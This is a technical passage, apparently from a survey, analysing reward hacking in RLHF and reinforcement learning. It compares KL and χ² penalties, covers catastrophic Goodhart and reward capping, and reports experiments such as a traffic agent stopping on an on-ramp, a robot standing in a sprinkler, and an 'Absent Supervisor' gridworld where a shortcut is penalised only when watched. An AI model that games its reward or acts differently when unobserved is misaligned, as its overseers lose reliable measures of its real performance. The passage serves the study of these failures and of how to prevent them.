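The squared distance between the proxies matters as much to the sensitivity condition as χ² does. Suppose P from the two-group example is the base distribution, and two proxies agree on ordinary outputs but differ by 1 on every exploit. Exploits make up one in a million base outputs, so the squared distance between the proxies is 0.000001. If the proxies induce P and Q, whose χ² divergence is about 100, then ε is at least 100 divided by 0.000001, or about 100,000,000.

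The rarity of B under the base distribution makes χ² large. It also makes the distance between the proxies small, because that distance is an average over the base distribution. The theorem uses the square root of ε, which is about 10,000, the same as the density ratio on B.

When the proxies differ only on B, this limits how much the share of exploits can grow. Suppose the proxies differ by d on B and the share rises from a to q. Then √(Cε) is at least (q/a − 1)/d, whatever the base distribution, because C makes up for any difference between the base and the old data. M/γ is at least d/2, so the theorem's condition can hold only if q/a is below 3, meaning that the exploits' share less than triples.

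The problem is worse when P(B) = 0. Two proxies that differ only on outputs outside the base support are at distance zero, so the theorem requires them to induce identical data. For example, two reward models that agree on the base support count as the same proxy even if one scores an exploit outside it at 10 and the other scores it at −10. If a policy responds to this difference at all, no finite ε exists.

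The next table compares this distance with two alternatives. For the parameter distance, we assume that one weight of the proxy multiplies a feature that is 1 on exploits and 0 elsewhere, and that this weight changes by 1.

| Distance between the proxies | Value | Smallest ε for TV | Smallest ε for χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square over the base | 0.001 | 10 | 100,000,000 |
| Change in parameters | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
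| Largest difference on any output | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

The worst-case distance in the last row suits a policy better than the base average does. Optimisation favours high scores wherever they occur, so it can exploit an error on one output in a million as much as an error on half of them. But switching to the worst-case distance does not fix the theorem. Refitting on P controls the difference between two refitted proxies only on average over P. Since B has a probability of one in a million, a mean squared difference of s² still allows a difference of 1,000s on B. The smallest √ε falls from 10,000 to 10, but going from the average back to the worst case multiplies it by 1,000, which returns it to 10,000.

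With parameter distance, the difficulty appears in the curvature of the loss. Only exploits carry information about the weight on the exploit feature, so without a penalty on the parameters, the expected loss over P has one millionth of the curvature in that weight that it would have if every output were an exploit. A penalty restores the curvature by pulling the weight towards zero. Parameter distance also depends on the units of the features, and for a network it has no fixed relation to how much the predictions change.

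### Averaging over induced data

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* measures the distance between proxies over D(f), the data that the current proxy induced, instead of over the base distribution. The convergence condition then no longer includes C, and refitting converges when √ε·M/γ is below 1. The new ε is never more than C times the old one, so if a loop with a convex, compact class met the old condition, it also meets the new one. In the two-group example, D(f) is P, which was already the base, so the smallest ε is still about 100,000,000.

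The paper also derives a smaller ε for Resample-if-Rejected, which would lower the required δ from 0.5 to about 0.44. But the last step of the derivation replaces a root-mean-square difference with its square, which is smaller when predictions differ by less than 1. The claim fails for rare groups. Suppose a proxy rejects everything in B and rejects every other output with probability δ. The data it induces contain B at only δ times its base rate. When this proxy is compared with one that differs only on B, the new ε approaches 1/δ² as B becomes rare. This equals the old Cε, so δ must still exceed 0.5.

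### Lower bounds and older data

The same paper addresses whether better proofs could relax these conditions by giving examples in which refitting converges no faster than the theorems predict. In the example for the W1 theorem, the data are normal with mean εθ, and each refit multiplies the distance from the stable point by exactly εβ/γ.

The examples for χ² rely on an incorrect formula. The appendix gives the χ² divergence between two normal distributions with standard deviation σ and means Δ apart as 1 − exp(−Δ²/2σ²). This never exceeds 1, although χ² has no upper limit. With the old mean at 0, the density ratio is exp((Δx − Δ²/2)/σ²), and the average of its square under the old distribution is exp(Δ²/σ²). Subtracting 1 gives the standard formula, exp(Δ²/σ²) − 1. At Δ = 3σ, the appendix formula gives 0.99 instead of 8,102. For small shifts, it gives half the correct value. The examples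 are therefore at least twice as sensitive as the proofs assume, and they do not establish the claimed rate.

A biased coin example establishes the paper's conclusion. Let the outcome z be 1 with probability ½(1 + aθ) and −1 otherwise. The proxy predicts the same number θ every time, θ must stay between −0.01 and 0.01, and the loss is ½(θ − z)². Each refit multiplies θ by a. With a = 0.9, the theorem bounds this factor by 0.909, and its true value is 0.9. Narrowing the range of θ brings the bound as close to the true factor as desired. So no proof can improve the χ² condition without further assumptions.

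The paper then considers refitting on a weighted combination of data from several rounds. It claims that averaging the last two data sets ensures convergence for √ε·M/γ up to about 1.155, provided C is close to 1. The proof uses 2m² as a bound on the squared distance the proxy moves in two rounds, where m is the most it can move in one. But that squared distance can reach 4m², and the improvement disappears when 4m² is used instead.

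The coin example confirms that the claim is wrong. With a = 1.1, the theorem's factor is about 1.11, which is within the claimed range. Averaging gives θ_{t+1} = 0.55(θ_t + θ_{t−1}). Under the paper's lemma, the steps between successive fits should shrink, but they eventually grow by 6.6% a round until θ reaches the edge of its range.

Averaging does help when the population reacts against the proxy, which makes a negative. Refitting on only the latest data then makes θ alternate in sign, and θ converges only if a is above −1. With the average of the last two data sets, it converges for any negative a above −2. Older data therefore damp an oscillation but do not stop a steady drift in one direction. With pooled data, a policy that alternates between an exploit and honest answers may settle, while one whose exploit rate rises every round may not.

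The paper's credit-scoring simulation fits this account. It used Resample-if-Rejected with δ = 0.55, where the network factor is 1.64 and the network guarantee does not apply. Using two data sets instead of one nearly halved the change in loss after each deployment, and longer windows reduced oscillations further. After 50 rounds, all versions, including the one refitted on the latest data alone, had nearly the same loss.

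Weighting old data cannot replace a new deployment. In another of the paper's examples, each deployment reveals one new coordinate of the stable point, and no combination of earlier data sets contains the remaining coordinates. Under the W1 assumptions, this limits any method that weights old data to a factor of at best half of εβ/γ.

### Is an infinite χ² a warning or a false alarm?

Suppose a network reward model has never seen group B and happens to score it highly. The policy moves to B, raters reject those answers, and the next refit lowers B's score. The policy then stops producing B entirely. If the developers refit on the latest data alone, nothing in those data keeps B's score low, so a flexible network may score it highly again, restarting the cycle. χ² is infinite at every policy shift, even though TV could be as small as 0.01 each time. The infinite value is appropriate here because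 the data used for each fit don't determine the scores of the next outputs.

In other cases, an infinite χ² is irrelevant. When the loan applicants all shift slightly, for example, χ² is infinite, but the W1 theorem can still prove convergence. χ² is also infinite if the policy gives a new output a probability of one in a trillion, but this changes the average gradient by at most 2M divided by a trillion. Large finite values are just as ambiguous. If an exploit's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in 100,000, χ² is 100, the same as in the two-group example, but the exploit ends up 1,000 times rarer than in that example.

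These cases differ in whether the old data determine the proxy's scores on the new outputs. A reward model with a few fixed features often cannot score an exploit separately from ordinary answers with similar features, so χ² can be infinite without harming the refit. A large network can give almost any small region its own score. The network guarantee relies on that flexibility to make κ small, so it must assume that the data keep covering every region where proxies might differ. A condition that allowed new support would need some other limit on how the network extrapolates.

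Developers can keep χ² small by changing the data or by adding a χ² penalty to policy training. Suppose they add known exploits to every data set so that the added exploits make up 1% of it. In the two-group example, the share of exploits in the fitting data rises from about 1% to 2%, and χ² falls from 100 to about 0.01, even if the policy never produced an exploit before. With this mixture as the base distribution, the smallest ε for two proxies that differ by 1 on exploits falls from 100,000,000 to about 1. This works only for exploits that the developers already know how to generate.

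## KL divergence and rare outputs with extreme scores

Developers who tune language models usually measure how far a policy π has moved from its starting version, π_ref, by KL(π‖π_ref), and seldom report chi-squared divergence (χ²). KL grows much more slowly than χ² when a rare output becomes common, so a policy can stay close to π_ref in KL while producing exploits far more often than π_ref does. How much this matters depends on how extreme the exploits' scores are.

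### Why a KL penalty is not a sensitivity bound

KL is easy to estimate. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so developers can sample from the policy and compare its log probabilities with the reference model's token by token. In the usual implementation, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, each token incurs a penalty of λ times the difference, where λ is the weight of the KL penalty (β in the account of RLHF). The softmax keeps the difference finite even for a response that the reference model would never produce in practice.

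Researchers also typically judge a method by the reward it reaches at a given KL divergence, according to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026).

However, KL(π‖π_ref) compares one policy with a fixed reference, whereas a sensitivity condition compares the policies that two different proxies induce, and their difference must shrink as the proxies get closer. Suppose a policy in the two-group example maximises its score within a KL budget of 0.082 nats. It raises the share of exploits to 1% if the proxy scores them 0.000001 above everything else, and drops them entirely if the proxy scores them 0.000001 below. TV between the two policies is 0.01 however small the difference in scores, so no finite ε satisfies the condition. Some RLHF implementations come close to using a fixed KL budget, because they adjust λ during training to keep KL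 near a target (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, *Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024).

A fixed λ gives a finite ε, at least for the exact maximiser. Suppose the scores of two proxies never differ by more than δ, and let D be the score difference divided by λ. KL between the two maximisers is at most half the largest variance D takes as one proxy changes gradually into the other. D has a range of at most 2δ/λ, so its variance is at most δ²/λ² and KL is at most δ²/(2λ²). The KL sensitivity, in the squared form that the convergence proof requires, is therefore at most 1/(2λ²).

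Wolf and colleagues used a λ of 0.0001, which makes this bound 50 million. For a reward model with fixed feature vectors of length 1 and a penalty of (γ/2)‖θ‖² on its weights, the proof guarantees convergence if λγ is above about 2.8. With their λ, γ would have to be above about 28,000, which would shrink the reward model's scores to nearly zero.

### What it costs to make a rare output common

Suppose a policy raises the probability of a rare group of outputs from p to η and changes nothing else within or outside the group. KL is then η log(η/p) for the group plus (1 − η) log((1 − η)/(1 − p)) for everything else. If η is small and p is much smaller, the second term is close to −η, which gives

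$$KL \approx \eta\left(\log\frac{\eta}{p} - 1\right), \qquad \chi^2 \approx \frac{\eta^2}{p}$$

Raising the group's probability from p to η gives a KL divergence of roughly η log(η/p), which depends on p only logarithmically. In the two-group example, KL is 0.082 and χ² is 100. If the exploits' initial probability were one in a trillion instead of one in a million, a policy with the same KL could still produce them 0.39% of the time, while a policy with the same χ² could produce them at most 0.001% of the time.

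KL alone reveals little about exploits, as best-of-n sampling shows. Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, so no response can become more than n times as likely. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, bounds the method's KL by log n − (n − 1)/n and its χ² by (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). For n = 1,000, these bounds are 5.9 nats and 499. Best-of-1,000 can raise the probability of a group of responses from one in a trillion to at most one in a billion, but another policy with a KL of 5.9 nats could produce that group 23% of the time.

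### A Pareto example

Suppose scores under the old policy follow a Pareto law with exponent 3 and minimum 1, so that the probability of a score above x is x⁻³. The mean score is 1.5. Outputs with scores above 1,000,000 have a total probability of 10⁻¹⁸ and an average score of 1,500,000. If the new policy raises their total probability to 0.001 and scales down the probabilities of all other outputs, the mean rises by about 1,500.

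The table compares this shift with two that move less probability to even higher scores.

| Scores above | New probability | Rise in mean | TV | KL(Q‖P) | χ²(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁻³ | 1,500 | 10⁻³ | 0.034 | 10¹² |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 1,500 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.000047 | 10¹⁵ |
| 10¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 1,500 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.00000006 | 10¹⁸ |

TV and KL approach zero while the rise in the mean stays the same. W1 between the two score distributions is 1,500 in every row. Refitting a proxy that predicts the mean score under squared error would also shift its prediction by 1,500.

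The variance of this Pareto law is 0.75, so the χ² bound from the convergence proof limits the rise in the mean to 0.87√χ². In the first row, the limit is about 870,000, far above the true value. But the bound is useful for constraining training, because keeping χ² at or below 1 limits the rise in the mean to 0.87, while no KL budget above zero limits it.

χ² fails in the same way when the tail is heavier. With an exponent of 1.5, the variance is infinite. Moving a share t^(−0.8) of the probability to scores above t raises the mean by about 3t^0.2, which grows without limit as t increases, while χ² is about t^(−0.1) and approaches zero.

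KL does limit the gain when extreme scores are rare enough. For any score s and any t > 0, a standard inequality gives

$$t\,\big(\mathbb{E}_Q s - \mathbb{E}_P s\big) \;\le\; KL(Q\Vert P) + \log \mathbb{E}_P \exp\!\big(t(s-\mathbb{E}_P s)\big)$$

If s is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, the best choice of t gives the earlier bound on the gain, σ√(2KL), which Mroueh applies to rewards. With σ = 1, a KL of 0.034 allows a gain of at most 0.26. Under the Pareto law, the last term is infinite for every t, so the inequality does not limit the gain.

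Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that when a policy maximises score minus λ·KL, its gain is exactly λ times the sum of KL(π‖π_ref) and KL(π_ref‖π). This result requires the average of exp(score/λ) under the reference policy to be finite, although they say it puts no restriction on the distribution of rewards. Under the Pareto law this average is infinite for every λ, and no maximiser exists.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

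Kwa and colleagues prove that the Pareto example is typical of heavy-tailed scores, meaning those whose upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Formally, the probability of exceeding x, multiplied by exp(tx), goes to infinity for every t > 0. For any such distribution with a finite mean, there is another with a mean as high as desired and a KL from the original as small as desired. They prove this by moving a small share of probability above a threshold and then raising the threshold, as in the table.

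A second theorem extends this to language models. It assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text and that each step appends the chosen token. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. If U is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and V is not, some policies have a KL close to zero, an arbitrarily high proxy score and a utility no better than the reference policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

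The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think KL and the proxy score are more likely to grow together during training, in which case utility might grow as well. They are more pessimistic about training with a KL target. Once a policy reaches the target, its rare hacks can become more severe with little increase in KL. They expect utility to end up near its starting level, though they don't prove this.

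They also give a positive result. If X and V are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the utility of the exact maximiser goes to infinity as λ approaches zero. The last step of the printed proof is circular, but a short direct argument works. The maximiser weights each response by exp(U/λ) = exp(V/λ) · exp(X/λ). Because X and V are independent, the factor exp(X/λ) doesn't affect the distribution of V. As λ falls, exp(V/λ) gives increasing weight to high V. The averages of both factors must stay finite as λ falls, which requires tails lighter than exponential.

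Independence is a strong assumption. In a counterexample, V is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Both have light tails, and the error averages zero at every level of utility. But the very highest scores come almost entirely from the large errors, so selecting for them never takes average utility above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, since among responses with large errors, selection still favours higher V.)

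### Are reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on the generated text. The distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous.

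A direct search for token sequences that Starling scored highly found that the best one had a log probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and a χ² of about 10⁵⁷⁸, and would raise average reward by less than 0.03. KL was an effective deterrent to this exploit, because a policy could gain far more at the same KL by restricting itself to the best-scoring one in 630,000 of the chat model's ordinary responses.

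Kwa and colleagues conclude that the rewards are consistent with light tails, but caution that a stronger search might find otherwise. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They observed heavy upper tails when they trained a policy to attack a reward model with nonsensical token sequences, but the theorem concerns scores under the reference policy, not the attacking policy.

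Tests on samples would detect a smooth heavy tail. With the Pareto law above, the highest of 16,000 scores would typically be around 25, which is 27 standard deviations above the mean. But the tests would probably miss an isolated cluster of exploits. Suppose exploits in the two-group example score H and everything else scores 0. Most samples of 16,000 would contain no exploits, so every score in them would be 0 and the tests would find no heavy tail.

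A reward model's scores on texts up to a given length cannot be heavy-tailed, because there are finitely many such texts, so their scores have a maximum. The scores in this example are sub-Gaussian, but the smallest valid σ is 0.19H, far above their standard deviation of 0.001H. With that σ, the KL bound on the gain is 0.077H, about eight times the true gain of 0.01H. The practical difficulty is therefore the size of σ, which developers cannot estimate from a sample that contains no exploits. The χ² bound has the same estimation problem.

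### Capping the scores

Developers can prevent catastrophic Goodhart by bounding the proxy's scores, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. If the scores in the Pareto example are capped at 100, moving 0.001 of the probability can raise the mean by at most 0.1. Mroueh points out that most reward models have no built-in bound because their last layer is linear, but developers can easily add one.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that a lower ceiling on the reward substantially reduced reward hacking in PPO training. Raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect, lowering the proxy's score but making the policy win more comparisons. The shape of the bounded function also mattered, as one that rose slowly, then jumped and levelled off was followed by hacking later in training.

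The cap also has to apply to each response. If developers cap only the average score, a policy can still reach the cap by producing a few responses with enormous scores, and the KL penalty is lowest when it does so as rarely as possible. Kwa and colleagues show that every near-optimal policy in this setting has a utility close to the reference policy's.

Capping rewards is a problem when large scores are genuine. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, where a cap removes any incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses. In Atari games, by contrast, researchers routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

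When developers refit the proxy, the cap has to limit the gradient of the proxy's loss. A reward model trained by squared error on raters' scores can have a very large gradient on one response, even if developers cap the model's score before passing it to the policy. Capping both the raters' scores and the model's predictions in the loss would bound the gradient, provided that the predictions change at a bounded rate with the parameters.

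### The coverage argument for chi-squared divergence

Capping doesn't answer another objection to KL, which Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, raise for rewards that are already bounded. A reward model can be accurate on average over the reference policy's responses and very inaccurate on responses that are rare among them. They measure how well the old data cover a new policy by the average density ratio π/π_ref under that policy, which equals 1 + χ²(π‖π_ref). (Their definition of χ² includes a factor of ½, so their formula has 2χ².)

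If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the old responses is e, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its average absolute error on the new ones:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|\text{error}| \;\le\; e\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\Vert\pi_{ref})}$$

In the two-group example with e = 0.01, the error on exploits could be as large as 10 because they make up only one in a million old responses. They make up 1% of the new responses, so the average error on those could reach 0.1, just under the bound of 0.1005.

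KL can't replace χ² here. If the probability of an exploit rises from one in a trillion to 0.39%, KL is again 0.082, but the error on exploits could now be 10,000 and the average error 39. Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 would rule out errors that large, but a reward model could still give a worthless response the highest possible score.

The two penalties also lead to different policies. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and λ is 0.1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Under a χ² penalty, the multiplier grows in proportion to the score instead of exponentially, and reaches only about 10.

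Huang and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has four possible answers. The reference policy gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half of the time. Two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of preference pairs in the data. The fourth answer is also worth 0. With n = 100, about 13% of data sets contain neither rare answer, and the fitted reward model may then swap their scores. If it does, at λ = 0.1 the policy with a KL penalty would give the rare worthless answer about 60% of the time. With the mixed penalty they recommend, which adds χ² to KL, the figure is about 3%. A larger λ would also prevent this failure under the KL penalty alone, but they construct a harder case in which no λ is good enough.

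Later work qualifies this argument but does not overturn it. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) shows that an algorithm with a KL penalty can learn efficiently from data that cover only a single good policy, if it is also pessimistic about uncertain rewards. With a class of divergences that includes χ² but not KL, an algorithm can learn at the same rate without pessimism or that coverage. Both results judge policies by reward minus the penalty, while Huang and colleagues compare them by reward alone.

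Zhang and colleagues extend the case to heavy tails by replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which equals log(1 + χ²) at order 2. Their theorem covers scores whose probability of exceeding t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^a), up to scale, for some a > 0. This includes many heavy-tailed distributions but no Pareto law. For these scores, any fixed Rényi budget of order above 1 bounds the gain in the proxy's score. The bound can rule out runaway scores, but it does not approach zero as the budget does, so it can't guarantee the small gradient shifts that the convergence proof needs near a stable point.

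A χ² penalty doesn't guarantee χ² sensitivity either. Used alone, it can reduce the probability of a low-scoring response to zero. If another proxy gives that response a high score, the two policies can have different supports, which the theorem of Mofakhami and colleagues doesn't allow. Mixing KL into the penalty prevents zeros, but the two policies can still assign very different probabilities to the same response. Suppose one proxy scores a very rare response at 1 and everything else at 0, and another scores that response at 0 and everything else at 1. With the mixed penalty at λ = 0.1, the response is about 71,000 times as likely under the first policy as under the second. With KL alone, the ratio is about 485 million.

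## Experiments that compare divergences in reward hacking

The penalties in the previous section compare two policies by their responses to a prompt. An agent that drives a car or controls an insulin pump acts many times in a row, so its policy can stay close to the reference policy at every step and still differ greatly from it over an episode. Suppose the reference policy never takes a certain action, and a new policy takes it with probability 0.001 at each of 2,000 independent steps. TV between the two policies' choices is only 0.001 at every step, but 86% of the new policy's episodes contain that action at least once.

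Deviations affect 0.1% of the agent's steps if it recovers from each one at the next step. But if the first deviation is irreversible, like a crash, about 57% of all steps come after it, in states the reference policy never reaches.

### Action distributions and occupancy measures

A divergence between action distributions compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action in a given state, then averages over the states that the new policy visits. A divergence between occupancy measures compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there:

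$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{t\ge 0} \alpha^t\, 1\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}$$

The discount factor α is slightly below 1 and gives later steps less weight. In the irreversible case above, the occupancy divergence is large even though the action divergence is tiny.

For KL, the occupancy divergence is at most the average action divergence divided by 1 − α. If each episode stops with probability 1 − α at every step, the KL between the two policies' complete histories up to the stopping point equals this limit. Keeping only the final state and action can't increase it. With α = 0.99, the occupancy divergence can be up to 100 times the average action divergence.

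*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports the main experiments that compare the two kinds of penalty. It also shows that they don't differ for an ordinary chatbot. If a whole response counts as one action, the two divergences are equal. If each token counts as an action, the discounted sum of the KL divergences at each token equals the occupancy KL divergence, because the state is the text so far and only one sequence of tokens leads to it.

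Laidlaw and colleagues expect action-distribution and occupancy-measure divergences to differ once developers train language models on multi-turn conversations or tool use. The two KL divergences would differ only if the state left out part of the transcript. The proof that they are equal assumes a deterministic environment, but this assumption is unnecessary. Given the transcript so far, a user's or tool's reply has the same probability under both policies, so it cancels from the density ratio.

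Per-token χ² divergences don't add up in this way. If each of 200 independent tokens has a χ² of 0.05, the whole response has a χ² of 1.05²⁰⁰ − 1, or about 17,000.

### A definition of reward hacking and a bound in χ²

Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward function a correlated proxy if it has a correlation r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

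In their traffic simulator, for example, the true goal is short commutes and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. The two are correlated when cars drive as people do. But a car trained on the proxy learns to stop indefinitely on the on-ramp, so highway traffic speeds up while the cars behind it never arrive.

Accurate reward models meet the definition automatically. If a model's mean squared error on the reference policy's data is a tenth of the true reward's variance, r is at least 0.9. But the definition puts almost no limit on scores in states the reference policy rarely visits.

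Let Δ_true and Δ_proxy be the rises in average true and proxy reward over the reference policy, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. The main theorem is

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\Vert\mu_{ref})}\right)$$

The proof uses the same inequality as the χ² version of the convergence proof. It standardises both rewards and subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. Under the reference policy, the result has mean zero and variance 1 − r², so its average under the new policy is at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Rearranging this bound gives the theorem, which requires the new policy to stay within the support of the reference policy's occupancy measure.

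In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) derive the exact worst case, which is the smallest rise in true reward compatible with a given r, χ² and Δ_proxy:

$$r\,\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\big(\chi^2-\Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2\big)}$$

This is a tighter bound, but the two are positive in exactly the same cases, namely when Δ_proxy exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²).

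Suppose the two groups in the example are occupancy measures, so χ² is 100, and the correlation r is 0.9. Neither bound then guarantees any improvement unless the proxy rises by more than 4.36 standard deviations. If the proxy's scores have standard deviation 1 on ordinary outputs and exploits score 100 above their mean, its average rises by only about 1. The true reward could fall by about 3.4 of its own standard deviations, because exploits are so rare under the reference policy that they barely affect the correlation.

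Action divergences do not support a guarantee of this kind. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any penalty in a broad class that includes KL and χ², there is some environment in which a policy improves its penalised score while its true reward falls. In their construction, an agent can move permanently from a good state to a bad one, and the proxy gives the bad state the higher value.

Suppose the agent slips out of the good state with probability 0.001 per step under the reference policy and 0.002 under the new one. The KL divergence between the two policies' choices in that state is below 0.0004, but with α = 0.999, the agent spends a third less time there.

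In the proof, α depends on the penalty, and heavier penalties require an α closer to 1. For a fixed α, the KL inequality above means that a heavy enough action penalty limits the occupancy divergence. The theorem therefore doesn't show that action penalties must fail in any particular environment.

### Five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty in these environments:

- **Traffic control:** the agent controls a few cars among simulated human drivers, as described above.
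- **Pandemic mitigation:** the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
- **Glucose monitoring:** the agent gives insulin to a simulated diabetes patient. The true reward measures health risk, while the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin.
- **RLHF:** a 1.4-billion-parameter language model trains against a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model stands in for the true reward.
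- **Tomato watering:** a robot in a small grid waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered.

Each run optimises one policy against a fixed proxy, without refitting the proxy on the new policy's data. The experiments therefore compare penalties within a single round of the refitting loop and can't show which penalty makes refitting converge.

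The researchers trained policies with five random seeds for every penalty and every weight λ. The table gives the median true reward at the best weight, with traffic and glucose rewards in thousands. State occupancy counts only the states visited, while state-action occupancy also counts the actions taken there.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
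| Action χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| State occupancy χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| State occupancy KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.62 |
| State-action occupancy χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| State-action occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 7.32 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
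| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

(The two tomato figures for occupancy KL are the best medians in the paper's full results. Its summary table has 7.07 and 6.86, which come from a larger weight.)

Without a penalty, the policy hacked the proxy in all five environments. The glucose results show most clearly why it matters whether the penalty compares actions or occupancy. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the shortfall accumulates, and the patient's glucose typically ends up far outside the healthy range. At their best weights, the action penalties prevented this but left the patient slightly worse off than under the reference policy. The state-action occupancy penalties achieved more than 80% of the improvement from training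 on the true reward.

Occupancy penalties also did better than action penalties in the pandemic and tomato environments. In the traffic environment, the advantage was small and depended on the version of the penalty. The χ² penalty on state occupancy did much worse there than either action penalty.

### Where KL did as well

The choice between KL and χ² often mattered less. With action penalties, the two performed similarly in every environment. KL gave the best result in the pandemic environment, although its scores varied more across seeds than those of the best χ² penalty. In the glucose environment, state-action KL came within 3% of χ², and both beat the reference policy over a fivefold range of penalty weights.

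χ² was clearly better for the tomatoes and more dependable in RLHF. The RLHF medians differ by only 0.13, but χ² beat the reference policy over a hundredfold range of weights, while KL did so over a threefold range. Laidlaw and colleagues also had a language model judge the trained policies' answers against the reference policy's. With χ², the five seeds won between 52% and 54% of comparisons. With KL, four did about as well, but the worst won only 12%, and the researchers attribute this to reward hacking.

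We would expect this if KL penalizes rare outputs too little, but one failure in five runs is weak evidence about how often KL fails.

Liu and colleagues point out that choosing the best weight requires the true reward, which developers do not have. A weight that is too high can also worsen results. With χ² on state-action occupancy, raising the glucose weight from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered the median from −47.5 to −113.3, well below the reference policy.

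### Estimating density ratios in unfamiliar states

Occupancy measures are hard to calculate directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish state-action pairs visited by the new policy from those visited by the reference policy. The classifier's output estimates the log density ratio for each pair. To penalize χ² divergence, their training algorithm, ORPO, subtracts an amount proportional to the density ratio from the proxy reward.

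The researchers cap the amount subtracted, because training crashed with numerical errors without one, so the penalty is not exactly χ² in practice. Beyond the cap, a state that has become a million times more common receives no larger a penalty than one that has become a thousand times more common. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller changed the results little.

They also drop the highest and lowest 1% of values when they estimate χ². In the two-group example, exploits make up 1% of the new outputs and account for nearly all of the χ² of 100, so this trimming would reduce the estimate to about zero. The penalty would still apply to exploits, because the estimate only sets its scale, but the estimate would be useless for checking the theorem's bound.

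The classifier can also miss unfamiliar states. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the original version of ORPO still visited some state-action pairs that the reference policy never visited. The true density ratio there is infinite, so an exact penalty would have ruled these visits out. They traced the problem to too few classifier updates in each training round. With more updates, the policies visited such pairs much less often and had better worst-case returns.

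They found no unvisited pairs in the pandemic and glucose environments, but caution that the classifier may have missed them. They prove that the classifier's average error over the reference policy's data shrinks as the sample grows. This guarantee helps little with rare exploits. In the two-group example, a classifier that gave group B a density ratio of 1 instead of 10,000 would have an average error of only 0.01 but miss almost all of the χ² divergence.

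Liu and colleagues also propose training against the worst-case formula above. This gave higher worst-case returns than ORPO, which is unsurprising since the method optimises that quantity. They exclude episodes that visit unseen pairs from these returns because the true reward there could be arbitrarily low, and they separately report how often such visits occur. The worst-case returns therefore don't cover strictly unseen outputs.

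### Can a penalty separate improvements from exploits?

Even a perfectly estimated divergence would penalise useful new behaviour. If improving on the reference policy requires visiting a state that the reference policy never visits, the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues cannot certify the improvement. They also construct environments in which a better policy exists within the reference policy's support and the theorem still cannot certify any gain.

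Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested how often this conflict arises in four gridworlds:

- In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but it can earn a bonus by pressing a tile that leads it to push the box down.
- In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut incurs a penalty only when a supervisor is present.
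- In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every tomato look watered.
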